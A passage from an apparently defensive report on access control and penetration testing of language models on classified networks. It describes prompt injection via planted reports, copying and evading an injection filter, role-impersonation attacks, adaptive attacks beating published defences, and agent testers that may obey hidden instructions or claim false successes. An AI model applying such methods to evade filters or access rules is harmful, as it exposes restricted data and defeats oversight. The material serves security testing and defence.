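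Staff start from the unclassified model, train A's adapter only on A's reports, and label the adapter Secret//A. When an analyst logs in, the server loads only the adapters that his label dominates. It must unload them before the next user's request, or that user could receive answers from the wrong compartment. The access decision again happens outside the model.

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of this idea in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*. AdapterSwap links each access level to its own adapters and combines them when a user sends a request. PermLLM ("permissioned" language models) groups records that require the same credentials into a domain and trains extra parameters for each domain. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) object in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* that such methods often assume clear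 boundaries between domains.

That assumption is a serious weakness for intelligence work. A report labelled Secret//A,B can't go into A's adapter or B's, because each has readers who lack the other compartment. It needs a third adapter, and five compartments could require 31. Combining adapters may also make the answers worse, because they weren't trained together. Zhang and colleagues add that the method is expensive to train and adapts poorly when permissions change. How well it adapts depends on the change. Giving an analyst access to A only requires loading another file, but moving a report from A to B means retraining both adapters.

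Adapters make most sense when a compartment has its own style or technical vocabulary that the model needs to learn. Facts are easier to correct when the model retrieves them than when an adapter is trained on them.

### A model that refuses by role

In the fourth design, one model serves everyone. The login system puts the user's role into the prompt, and the model answers or refuses based on that role. This design needs no extra adapters or copies, but access depends on the model's statistical judgement.

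Almheiri and colleagues tested this with two imaginary organizations of 20 roles each. They made four datasets, each with 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test requests, half of which the system was supposed to refuse. Some models only output whether to grant a request, and others wrote the answer or refusal.

The most accurate system on one pair of datasets was a small text classifier, which was right 90 percent of the time but granted 18.9 percent of the forbidden requests. On the other pair, the most accurate was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was right 89.3 percent of the time but granted 25.2 percent of the forbidden requests. The models that wrote their own answers granted between 24 and 50 percent of them.

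Nearly all the systems were good at refusing people from outside the organization. They did much worse when an employee asked for something above their role, and even the best system wrongly granted about 18 percent of those requests. Such requests are the usual problem on a classified network, where everyone has a clearance but the compartments it covers vary. Users could also claim a different role in their prompts. A model trained on such claims resisted 87 percent of them on average, compared with 70 percent for a model without that training.

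Klisura and colleagues used a task with clearer right answers, in which a model turns a question into a database query. They gave each of 233 databases four roles with different permissions, which produced about 55,000 questions labelled as permitted or forbidden. They compared a model that decided for itself whether a question was permitted, a second model that checked the first one's query, and models fine-tuned to follow the permissions.

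The second model usually helped. In the harder of the two database collections, the best pair refused 94.8 percent of forbidden questions, so about one in 20 got through. A fine-tuned Mistral model refused 92.9 percent of forbidden questions on databases like those in its training, but 80.7 percent in the harder collection, where 44 percent of its refusals were mistakes. All three designs got worse as the access rules grew longer, which is discouraging for agencies because their rules are long. The two-model design's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken refusals and is 1 for a perfect system, fell from 0.90 with short rules to 0.69 with long ones.

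The team established the right answers for this test with a conventional program that checked the tables and columns each question needed against the role's permissions. A database can run a similar check on every query a model writes and reject forbidden ones, whatever the model decided. So there is little reason to let a model make the final decision about access when the information is in a database.

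Activation-based control steers the model while it works. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates from a prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same question, activations formed separate clusters depending on the user's permissions. They averaged the activations for each permission p to get an anchor c_p, and measured how far a new request's activations h were from the user's anchor. If h is close, the model answers normally, and if it is very far away, the system refuses. In between, the system changes the activations:

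h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σⱼ (c_j − h)

The second term pulls h towards what the user is allowed to see. The third pushes h away from the anchors for each permission j that the user lacks. The coefficients α and β set the strength of these two effects.

The team tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using 11,000 questions about five company departments. The rate of restricted terms in the answers fell from 2.5 to 4.7 percent with a generic prompt to between 0.5 and 0.9 percent. Attacks in which the user impersonated another role succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent under the generic prompt and 28 to 31 percent when the prompt spelled out the access rules. Answers took 10 to 25 percent longer. The security improvement is large, but a persistent user can try more than once. At 8.4 percent per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts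 would succeed 58 percent of the time.

A model trained on data from compartments A and B keeps the same label even if it gets better at refusing requests. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, an analyst cleared only for A may not query it, because its weights still contain material from B and its refusals sometimes fail. Refusal training is more useful as a second safeguard added to filtered retrieval, where it can stop some accidental disclosures among people who already have formal access.

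### Answers, logs and caches

Answers need labels under any design. By default, an answer takes the join of the labels of all its inputs, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes as a conservative approximation. If the model received nine passages from A and one from B, the answer is Secret//A,B even if the model used nothing from B. An analyst who wants to share the answer with a colleague cleared for A but not B can ask again with B's passages excluded. The new answer can carry the lower label without anyone judging which passages each sentence came from.

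A log entry needs the lowest label that covers both the prompt and the answer. A single file with everyone's entries needs a label that covers them all, so the security officer who reads it must have access to every compartment. Splitting the log by label reduces the access each reader needs but makes it harder to notice someone who probes several compartments a little at a time.

Caches are easier to overlook. To save time, a server might store an answer and reuse it when someone repeats the question. If the first analyst had access to A and B and the second only to A, the second receives material from B even though the search filter worked correctly. The software therefore has to check the stored answer's label before returning it. If a server responds faster to text it has processed before, a user can also paste in a suspected passage and learn from the delay whether someone else has recently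 used it. This is the kind of covert channel that Sandhu says the model does not protect against, and the simplest remedy is a separate cache for each label.

In the search index, each list of numbers that represents a passage should also keep that passage's label, because the list is derived from classified text.

### Agents with their own accounts

An agent is harder to label because it reads, writes and runs for a long time. Each document it opens can raise the label of its context (the text it is working from), and the label never drops again. If an agent reads a Secret//A report and then a Secret//B report, its context becomes Secret//A,B, and it may no longer save a file in A's folder, even one that concerns only A. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns that a context label can quickly become too restrictive in this way. One remedy is to have a second model read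 the restricted report separately and give the agent only a reference to the result. The agent can then pass the result to a permitted folder without reading it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) suggests that an agent's label can also be a set of permitted users. If analysts 1, 2 and 3 may read one report and analysts 2, 3 and 4 another, only analysts 2 and 3 may read a summary of both. *APPA* (2026) adds a trust level to the list of readers, to record whether the agent has read something suspicious. New material can only shorten the list or lower the trust level. The trust level provides some of the protection against tampering that Bell–LaPadula lacks.

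*APPA* also lets data from tools that haven't been labelled yet pass through intermediate steps, and records that the source is unresolved, so the agent doesn't have to stop at once. On a classified network, the software should still resolve the label before anything reaches a person or a file.

Labelling every tool and database takes work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that labels agents, tools, document stores and the results that tools return. Very detailed rules may need updating whenever staff add a tool, while coarse rules block legitimate work. An agency with many compartments needs detailed rules, so it should probably limit the number of tools.

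An agent's account creates a further risk if it has more access than the person using it. Suppose an agency gives an agent an account that can open all five compartments so that it can serve everyone. An analyst cleared for A asks it for a summary, the agent reads a report from B under its own account, and the file system sees nothing wrong. To prevent this, the software should allow each request only what both the agent and the analyst may read:

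C_request = C_agent ∩ C_analyst

The level should likewise be the lower of the two. If one agent hands a task to another, the request has to include the analyst's label, because the second agent would otherwise see only the first agent's account. An agent that runs overnight has no analyst making the request, so an official has to decide in advance which compartments it needs. Its morning report may go only to people who have access to everything it read.

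## What happens in a penetration test of a deployed model?

In a penetration test, an authorized team attacks a system to see which of its protections fail and what an attacker could then reach. If the system includes a language model, the team attacks the server and network as it would on any other system, tries to manipulate the model, and checks whether a manipulated model can open documents or send messages that it shouldn't. On a classified network the test can take weeks, and much of the work comes before the team sends the model any hostile prompts.

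### Scans, exercises and evaluations

A vulnerability scan is mostly automatic. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, a scan only checks for known weaknesses, whereas penetration testers exploit them to see how far an attacker could get. On an AI server, a scan might report that a library is out of date, and a penetration tester would use the flaw in that library to try to copy the model's weights. Scanners compare software with lists of published flaws, which don't include a particular model's tendency to follow instructions in documents, so a server can pass a scan while running a model that is easy to mislead.

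In a red-team exercise, a team imitates a particular enemy and usually gives the defenders no warning, so the exercise also tests the people who watch the network. A red team may need only one way in and tries to stay unnoticed, while penetration testers typically look for as many weaknesses as they can in the time available. AI companies use "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any attempt to get a harmful answer out of a model, so an agency that receives a supplier's red-team results should check whether anyone attacked the server, the document store or the tools.

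A performance evaluation measures how well the model does its job on ordinary inputs. Analysts were evaluating performance when they found that 9 of the summarizing model's 200 summaries left out something important. The 400 reports with hidden instructions tested the model's security. A good result on either test is very little evidence about the other.

### What the rules require

CA-8, the security control for penetration testing, is a single sentence with two blanks. The organization fills in how often to test and which systems or components to include, according to Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, which reproduces the control. An owner could comply by testing only the login server every five years, if the authorizing official accepted that. According to NIST's explanatory text, copied in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, testers should have proven skills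 in network, operating-system or application security. Two optional additions call for an independent team, CA-8(1), and red-team exercises, CA-8(2). Open Security Architecture lists CA-8(1) only for systems with a high rating.

A team could have all of those skills but no one who understands machine learning. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE guide to securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), warns that assessors who learned their criteria on conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI.

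DoD's AI guide lists penetration testing (CA-8) only for the development stage, where it applies to both the infrastructure layer and the model. For systems in use, the nearest entries are control assessments (CA-2), continuous monitoring (CA-7) and vulnerability scanning (RA-5), none of which requires attacking the system. An owner who followed these lists literally could penetration-test a model in the laboratory and never again, even after connecting it to real documents and tools. Elsewhere in the guide, DoD says that AI needs testing under realistic, contested conditions to confirm that defences against supply-chain threats work.

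DoD (2025) requires contracts for cloud services to include independent testing by an accredited DoD Cyber Red Team that imitates real threats. On paper, this makes the requirement for serious testing clearer for a model in a commercial cloud than for one on a headquarters' own server.

Most American testers take their method from SP 800-115, NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from 2008. It isn't binding on national security systems and predates language models by a decade, but its three phases still work. In planning, the team settles the targets, threats and limits. In execution, it finds weaknesses and confirms them where appropriate. Afterwards, it looks for root causes, recommends repairs and writes a report. NIST notes that tests tend to be narrow because testers, unlike real attackers, run out of time. A review of documents and settings is more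 likely than a test to reveal mistakes in policy and configuration, so a good assessment includes both.

DoD (2024) sets out who may attack its networks in an instruction on cyber red teams. The National Security Agency certifies each team, and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, accredits it to work across DoD's networks. An authorizing official must then permit each event. A team has to be able to work in three roles:

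- As a tester, it attacks a system that DoD is acquiring, and may do so openly alongside the system's owner.
- As an assessor, it attacks a live network, and only a few "trusted agents" in the organization know what it is doing.
- As an aggressor, it plays the enemy in a military exercise.

The instruction lists radio links, control systems, weapons and cross-domain gateways among the technologies a team may face. Machine-learning models are not on the list, though nothing excludes them. In April 2025, DoD approved a separate work role for red-team specialists, according to its *DCWF Readiness Bulletin*.

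### Authority, people and a place to test

Suppose the headquarters from the earlier example has turned its summarizing model into an assistant for the same 300 analysts, still on a Secret network. The assistant searches a store of 40,000 reports, about 6,000 of which only named groups of analysts may read. It can also save files in shared folders and send messages within the network. Engineers have fine-tuned the model on 2,000 reports that every analyst may read. A small second model, the filter, screens each retrieved passage for hidden instructions before the assistant receives it. The assistant has been in use for a month, and the authorizing official wants a penetration test before extending its approval. (The system and all the results below are invented.)

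The official signs a document that permits five named people to attack listed machines between two dates. Without it, the testers could be committing the crimes they are imitating. The document comes with rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints that an organization sets before a security test starts. For this test they cover the following:

- Targets. The team may attack the assistant, the filter, the document store and the server. The gateway to other networks is out of bounds because another organization runs it.
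- Forbidden actions. The team may not flood the live server, alter real reports or send messages to anyone outside the test.
- Accidents. A tester who opens a real restricted report stops reading, notes its number and tells the security officer.
- Stopping. Either side can end the test with a phone call, and must do so if there are signs of a real intruder.
- Findings. The two sides agree beforehand which results will count, so that nobody can move the line afterwards.

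Each tester needs a Secret clearance and need-to-know for whatever the attacks might expose. To limit that exposure, the headquarters puts a few dummy reports in every restricted folder, each containing a unique made-up phrase. If a tester with an ordinary account gets the assistant to repeat one of the phrases, this proves that the folder is open to ordinary accounts, and the tester hasn't had to read any real intelligence.

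The headquarters also has to choose whether to test the live system or a replica. NIST warns that any direct contact with a system can halt it unexpectedly. With a language model, a hostile report planted in the live document store could also mislead an analyst who doesn't know about the test. A replica avoids both risks, but it has to stay on the classified side because its copy of the fine-tuned weights is as secret as the original.

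Testing on a replica full of invented reports will miss some of the worst mistakes, because the replica lacks the real folders and their permissions, which may be wrong. The team therefore spends two weeks on a replica and then three days as an assessor on the live system, where it may only read. The trusted agents have signed nondisclosure agreements and may not reveal the team's targets or when it starts, so the headquarters also learns whether its security staff notice the attack.

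Bringing in the tools takes longer than most people expect. One authorization is meant to cover an accredited team's tool kit on all DoD networks, so the team doesn't need separate approval at each site. But tools for attacking models are newer and may not be in the kit. Many also use a second language model to write hostile prompts and score the answers, and those that reach it over the internet won't work behind an air gap. The team then has to import its own attacking model, and one with 8 billion weights adds 16 gigabytes to the transfer. The tools and the model go through the same scans and hash checks as any other software. Forgetting a library can delay the test by days, and the team won't have attacks published after the transfer.

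### A threat model from ATLAS

A threat model lists who might attack, what they want and the steps they could take to get it. The team builds its threat model from ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue that DoD also used for its guide. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment) and technique (how they do it), as does ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, from which ATLAS takes this arrangement. The entries in ATLAS come from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams and security researchers.

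DoD's 23 attacks on systems in use are less helpful for planning because the list is flat. "Train Proxy Model" and "Verify Attack" stand beside "Intellectual Property Theft", although the first two are preparations and the third is a result. The team puts the steps back in order, and ends up with three attackers:

1. A foreign service writes a report that it expects American collectors to pick up. The search retrieves it, the filter passes it, the assistant obeys a hidden instruction, and a tool carries the instruction out.
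2. An analyst with an ordinary account uploads passages to learn what the filter catches, trains a copy of the filter, and uses the copy to write a report that will get through.
3. Someone at a supplier, or along the delivery route, alters a model update, and the server loads it.

Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements: the environment (servers and networks), the platform (the operating system and AI software), the model and the data. The testing team writes down which element is supposed to stop each step of an attack. Nothing appears to stop the last step of the first attack, in which a tool acts on the instruction, so the team puts that step at the top of the test plan.

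ATLAS contains only publicly disclosed attacks, and intelligence services are unlikely to have contributed their best ones, so the team keeps two of its days free for ideas that aren't in the catalogue.

### The servers and the network

NIST distinguishes external tests, which start outside an organization's perimeter, from internal tests, which start with the access of a trusted person or of an intruder who has already broken in. A Secret network has no public address to probe, so almost all testing here is internal. NIST recommends running external tests first, because testers who have seen the inside know things that a real outsider wouldn't. For the same reason, the team starts internal testing with an analyst's account, moves on to the system's documentation, and asks for the weights and an administrator's account only in the second week.

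The testers use the analyst's account to list every service they can reach and to try to gain more privileges. They check whether the account can open the weight files, the prompt logs or stored answers. They use an unregistered machine to request the model's data key from the key server. They also check the accelerator's memory for data left over from other users' requests.

The worst result of the test comes on the second morning. The search software keeps its index in a database that accepts connections without a password from any machine on the same part of the network, because nobody changed the default setting. A tester connects to it directly and reads the dummy phrases from all the restricted folders. The search software's permission filter works correctly, but the direct connection bypasses it. The tester doesn't need a prompt, so the filter for hidden instructions and the model's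 training don't protect the data either.

A team of machine-learning specialists might well have missed this. DoD notes in its guide that current AI scanning tools do not replace ordinary scanners for the infrastructure layer, and penetration testers have the same reason to keep their older methods.

### The model

A security finding is a repeatable way to break a rule that the system is supposed to enforce under its security plan. An odd or wrong answer isn't a finding on its own. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, the testers record the exact version of the model, its settings, the full prompt and the number of attempts.

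| Test | What the team measures | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | How often a copy of the filter gives the same verdict as the original on new passages, and how many queries the copy took | 90 percent agreement or more, from one ordinary account, without an alarm |
| Membership inference | How well an attack separates training reports from similar reports that were not used in training | Evidence that a restricted report was in the training data |
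| Evasion | The share of hostile passages that the filter catches at first but misses after rewording | More than 5 percent that get past the filter and still work on the assistant |
| Prompt injection | How often the assistant attempts an action that a hidden instruction requested and the user did not | Any completed action that breaks an access rule |
| Loading of model files | Whether the server refuses each unapproved file before opening it | Any unapproved file that loads |

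To test extraction, the team targets the filter because the large model has far too many weights to copy through its answers. The assistant shows a warning whenever the filter blocks a passage, so anyone who uploads text can tell whether it was blocked. Over four days, one tester uploads 3,000 passages and trains a copy on the results. The copy agrees with the original on 93 percent of 1,000 new passages, and no alarm goes off.

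The rate at which the copy agrees with the filter can mislead if the passages are badly chosen. If 950 of the 1,000 had been clean and the filter had passed them all, a copy that called everything clean would have agreed with the filter at least 95 percent of the time without catching any hostile passages. The team avoids this by using 500 clean passages and 500 hostile ones.

For membership inference, the testers use the replica's weights to compute exact probabilities for 500 reports from the training set and 500 similar ones from outside it. The usual ranking score is 52 percent, which is close to guessing, but this score is an average, so it can be low even when a few reports are exposed. When the testers set the attack to flag only the reports it scores as most likely to be members, it flags 30, and 25 of them (83 percent) were in the training set.

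It still isn't a finding, because every analyst is allowed to read those 2,000 reports. The team first checks whether a restricted report slipped in by comparing the training list with the folder permissions, which takes an hour and gives a more certain answer than the attack could. The team finds none. If the engineers had lost the list, the attack would have been the only evidence.

In the evasion test, the team takes 200 hostile passages that the filter catches and tries out rewordings of each one on the stolen copy, where nobody is logging the attempts. It then submits each reworded passage to the real filter once. Sixty get through, but some of the rewording has spoiled the instruction, and only 30 still influence the assistant. The team therefore reports a success rate of 15 percent. With an image model, the testers would measure how far accuracy falls for a change of a given size,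 using only changes that an enemy could make with paint or cloth.

Prompt injection is easiest to score when a program can check whether the assistant followed the hidden instruction. The team plants 200 dummy reports in the replica, most of them containing an instruction to save a made-up phrase in a particular folder or send it to a test account. A program then looks for the phrase, so nobody has to judge from the tone of an answer whether the attack worked. An instruction to leave something out is harder to score, so the testers ask the same question several times with the planted report in the store and several times without it, and compare the answers.

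For the last test, the team submits three files through the normal update route. The first contains code that would write a harmless line to a log if the server ran it. The second is the approved model with one byte changed. The third is last year's version, which has a valid signature and a weakness that the supplier has since fixed. The server refuses the first two and loads the third. Its signature check works as designed, but the server has no list of versions it should no longer accept.

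### From the model to its tools

A model that obeys a hidden instruction has done limited damage until some other software acts on the result. The team therefore follows all 200 planted reports to the end:

| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Planted in the store | 200 |
| Retrieved for a relevant question | 160 |
| Passed by the filter | 48 |
| Obeyed by the assistant | 24 |
| Carried out by the tools | 6 |

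The overall rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

160/200 × 48/160 × 24/48 × 6/24 = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.03

Reporting only the final 3 percent would hide where the defences are weak. The assistant followed half of the instructions that reached it, which is a very poor result, and most of the protection came from the filter and the limits on the tools. The breakdown also shows that the easiest repair is to reduce the last rate to zero. The overall rate would then be zero even if the model still followed every instruction that reached it.

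In 18 of the 24 cases, the tools blocked the action because the user had no access to the folder or because a message needed a person's approval. In each of the other six, an analyst from a restricted group asked a question, and the search correctly gave the assistant a dummy report from that group's folder along with the planted report. The assistant then followed the instructions in the planted report and saved a note containing the restricted phrase to a folder that all 300 analysts can open.

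The engineers had confirmed that both the analyst and the assistant were allowed to write to that folder. The software should also have applied the Bell–LaPadula rule on writing by checking, before it saved anything, that everyone who could open the folder was allowed to read everything the assistant had just read.

The testers then look at what an attacker could do next. They search the assistant's standing instructions for passwords and find none. They also find that a saved file could carry a hidden instruction into the next person's session, because the search indexes the shared folders every night. One successful injection could therefore plant others. The rules of engagement require the team to stop at this point, delete the notes and describe in the report how the injection could spread, instead of demonstrating it.

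### Grading, repair and retest

Under DoD's instruction, a red team reports as soon as it finishes, and describes each weakness, how the team exploited it and any effect on the mission. In this case the report is Secret, because it explains how to steal data from a Secret system. The company that wrote the search database has no cleared staff, so the team also writes a short unclassified description of the unsafe default setting, which a reviewer approves before it leaves the network.

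Public databases typically provide severity scores for known flaws in software libraries. No such score exists for this assistant's tendency to copy restricted text, so the team must rate the severity based on how easy the attack is and how much harm it could do.

| Finding | Grade | Repair | Status after the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search database needs no password | Critical | Require a login and block the port for analysts' machines | Closed |
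| The assistant can copy restricted text into open folders | High | Compare the folder's readers with everything the assistant has read | Closed |
| An analyst can copy the filter and evade it | Moderate | Hide the verdicts and raise an alarm after many blocked uploads | Open |
| The server loads outdated signed models | Moderate | Keep a list of approved versions | Closed |

The second finding would be critical if the assistant could send text outside the network. Because it can't, an attacker needs an accomplice with an account, which makes the attack harder, though insiders are one of the main threats on a classified network. Another team might have graded the finding differently. DoD requires high and critical scan results to be fixed or justified, but its AI guide has no such rule for findings about a model. The headquarters applies the rule to both, which seems the only sensible reading.

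After the repairs, the team repeats every attack that worked and adds some variations, in case the engineers blocked only the exact versions in the report. The assistant now follows 25 of the planted instructions, slightly more than before, but the tools carry out none of them. The analysts also grade another batch of ordinary summaries, because a stricter filter could easily block harmless reports.

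The results go into the authorization package with the scans and other evidence on the model. The open finding goes into the plan of action and milestones with an owner and a date. The official extends the approval on condition that the team tests again each year and whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. This condition also fills in the blanks in CA-8. If the retest had failed on the second finding, the official could have approved the assistant with its save function switched off.

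In March 2020, DoD's inspector general found that the department handled red-team findings haphazardly, HSToday reported, and the 2024 instruction cites that audit as one of its reasons. An organization that a red team has tested must now write a plan for correcting the findings and submit it with a formal report. It must also reset the network, which includes destroying any list of the team's internet addresses. Otherwise the defenders could detect the next test by looking for the same addresses, without learning whether they can detect an enemy.

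### AI agents as testers

Much of this work is repetitive, such as rewording 200 passages, trying every account against every folder, and asking the same question with a slightly different document in the store. An AI agent can do these tasks continuously. It could also help relieve a shortage of testers. DoD requires its components to report each year how many requests for red teams went unmet, which suggests that it expects some unmet requests.

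DoD's rules don't quite fit an agent. The instruction defines a red team as a group of military, civilian or contractor personnel, so an agent would presumably count as one of the team's tools, and the team would be answerable for what it does. DoD wants a standard process for establishing that such tools are safe and reliable. That is feasible for a port scanner, which does the same thing every time, but harder for an agent, which chooses its own next step and might try things its developer can't list in advance.

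An agent that opens one of the planted reports may also follow the hidden instruction itself, and a real attacker could leave text on a server for that purpose. The agent's working notes will hold passwords and pieces of Secret reports, so they need the same protection as the system's logs. The agent may also claim a success that never happened, so the testers can demand one of the dummy phrases as proof.

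The most serious risk is that the agent attacks the wrong target. If someone misconfigures the test environment so that an address in the exercise leads to a real organization's server, the agent may break into that server while following the testers' instructions.

A human tester who notices an unfamiliar organization's name on a login page will probably stop and call someone to check, but an AI agent may treat the page as the next part of the exercise. Telling the agent to stay within the agreed targets helps, but the test is needed because models don't follow instructions reliably, so the network around the agent has to enforce those limits.

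An air gap keeps the agent off the internet but doesn't protect other computers on the same side of the gap. If someone connected the replica to the wrong network switch, an agent could attack a real command's server or plant malicious code in a software library that other offices on the network use.

For an agent, the headquarters should block every connection from the replica except those on a short list, and a person should confirm the block before each run by trying to reach a forbidden address. The agent gets accounts that exist only on the replica and expire when the test ends. Its activity log goes to a machine it can't reach, and a tester watches the log and can cut the power. Afterwards the team wipes the replica, including any software the agent wrote.

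These precautions aren't possible on the live system, where the real folders and accounts have to be accessible. It therefore makes sense to have agents do the repetitive work on the replica and people do the three days of testing on the live network.

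## How far can the results of such a test be trusted?

If a team attacks a model 300 times and never succeeds, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 1 percent. Suppose each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate that the team can't rule out is the one at which 300 straight failures would happen 5 percent of the time:

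(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of attempts.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05 percent, and the team would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a success to establish it. The summarizing model in the earlier example followed 6 of 400 hidden instructions, or 1.5 percent, but by the same reasoning its true rate could be almost 3 percent.

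These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the attempts were independent and resembled what an enemy would try. Three hundred attempts that reword the same ten ideas are not independent, and they test little more than those ten ideas.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Suppose an attacker has 100 ideas for hiding an instruction in a report. Ninety-nine never work and one works 60 percent of the time, so the average success rate across all 100 is 0.6 percent, or about one success in 167 attempts. But an attacker who notices which idea worked can drop the rest, and then needs fewer than two attempts per success on average. A testing team that never thought of that idea will report no successes, however often it repeats the other 99.

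Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks of this kind on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. Designers often test against a fixed list of known attacks, or with generic search software that takes no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and repeated a simple loop. Software or a person proposes some prompts, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 percent of the time. The results for five defences against prompt injection show how little the type of defence mattered:

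| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to screen the input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

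A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the first two defenses, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent success rate against theirs.

These percentages come from a long search that assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so they don't show that a single planted report would work 95 times in 100. When the team attacked screening models such as PIGuard, it also gave the search software the screen's confidence in each verdict. A foreign service that plants a report for American collectors gets no such feedback from a Secret network. But it may be able to practise on the public version of the same model, and an insider can copy the filter, as the tester did in the earlier example. The high rates are therefore a fair warning about a patient attacker with some access, but they probably overstate the risk from an outsider with only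 one attempt.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 percent. This compares a crowd with a single algorithm, and automated attackers have probably improved since October 2025. Still, an agency that relied only on automated testing would have missed nearly a third of these weaknesses.

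Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. At best, it shows that attackers tried hard to break the defence and failed. The effort behind a clean result therefore matters as much as the result, and an authorizing official should ask who the attackers were, how long they had, and what they knew about the defences.

### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs large public contests with support from the UK AI Security Institute and the major AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios with simulated tools. About 62,000 attempts (3.4 percent) worked, and every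 model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside data, a risk for any system that reads collected documents, worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for instructions that contestants typed directly.

The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With ten attempts from this set, the success rate approached 100 percent for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. By comparison, ten independent attempts at the contest's average rate would succeed at least once about 30 percent of the time. An enemy with a good collection of old attacks can therefore succeed much more often than the contest's average attacker.

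A follow-up paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

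The seventeen-fold difference between the two is useful to anyone choosing a model. But a team making 300 attempts of average quality against the better one would have a 22 percent chance of seeing no success. An attacker making 100 such attempts would have a 39 percent chance of at least one.

The number of successes also rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find. A two-week test that ends because the money runs out has probably missed some weaknesses too.

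The contest made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice, because attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn and couldn't adjust to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

The success rate also depends on what one counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack many times before submitting it to the judges, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate is 12.8 percent when measured against submissions, instead of 3.2 percent. Two red teams could correctly report success rates for the same model that differ by a factor of four.

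Both contests tested models that their makers have since replaced. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the second contest several times up to August 2026 and has since added a three-week bug bounty on agents in commercial use. Reflection, one of the companies with a DoD agreement for classified networks, co-sponsors the bounty. Repeated testing is more useful than a single contest because the scenarios and models change each time.

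Some evidence also suggests that several defences together slow attackers down. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 percent solved the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the last one, which had defences in several steps. Stopping two thirds of skilled attackers might be enough for a shop's chatbot, but a foreign intelligence service targeting a classified system can hire from the remaining third.

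### What is public from defence

DoD tested ChatGPT for months before adding it to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on the military version began in February, and OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, but the launch came at the end of August. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The official said the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

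Having one agency attack what another has built is sensible, but the approval covers only sensitive unclassified information. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) notes that DoD is developing and testing AI for classified networks separately. Neither outlet reported how many attacks the agencies tried or how many worked, so readers can't apply even the simple arithmetic above.

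DoD has also tried crowdsourced testing, in a pilot whose results it announced in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested language models for two possible medical uses and produced over 800 findings of potential weaknesses and biases. That count can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of attempts, and the testers were looking for bad advice rather than attacking the models as an enemy would. But medical staff know which mistakes would hurt a patient, and intelligence analysts could likewise identify harmful mistakes by a model that summarizes field reports.

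DARPA, DoD's advanced research agency, has a program aimed more directly at enemy attacks. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build a red team with the tools and skills to attack AI in battlefield systems. A permanent red team could adapt its attacks to each system, unlike a fixed list of attacks.

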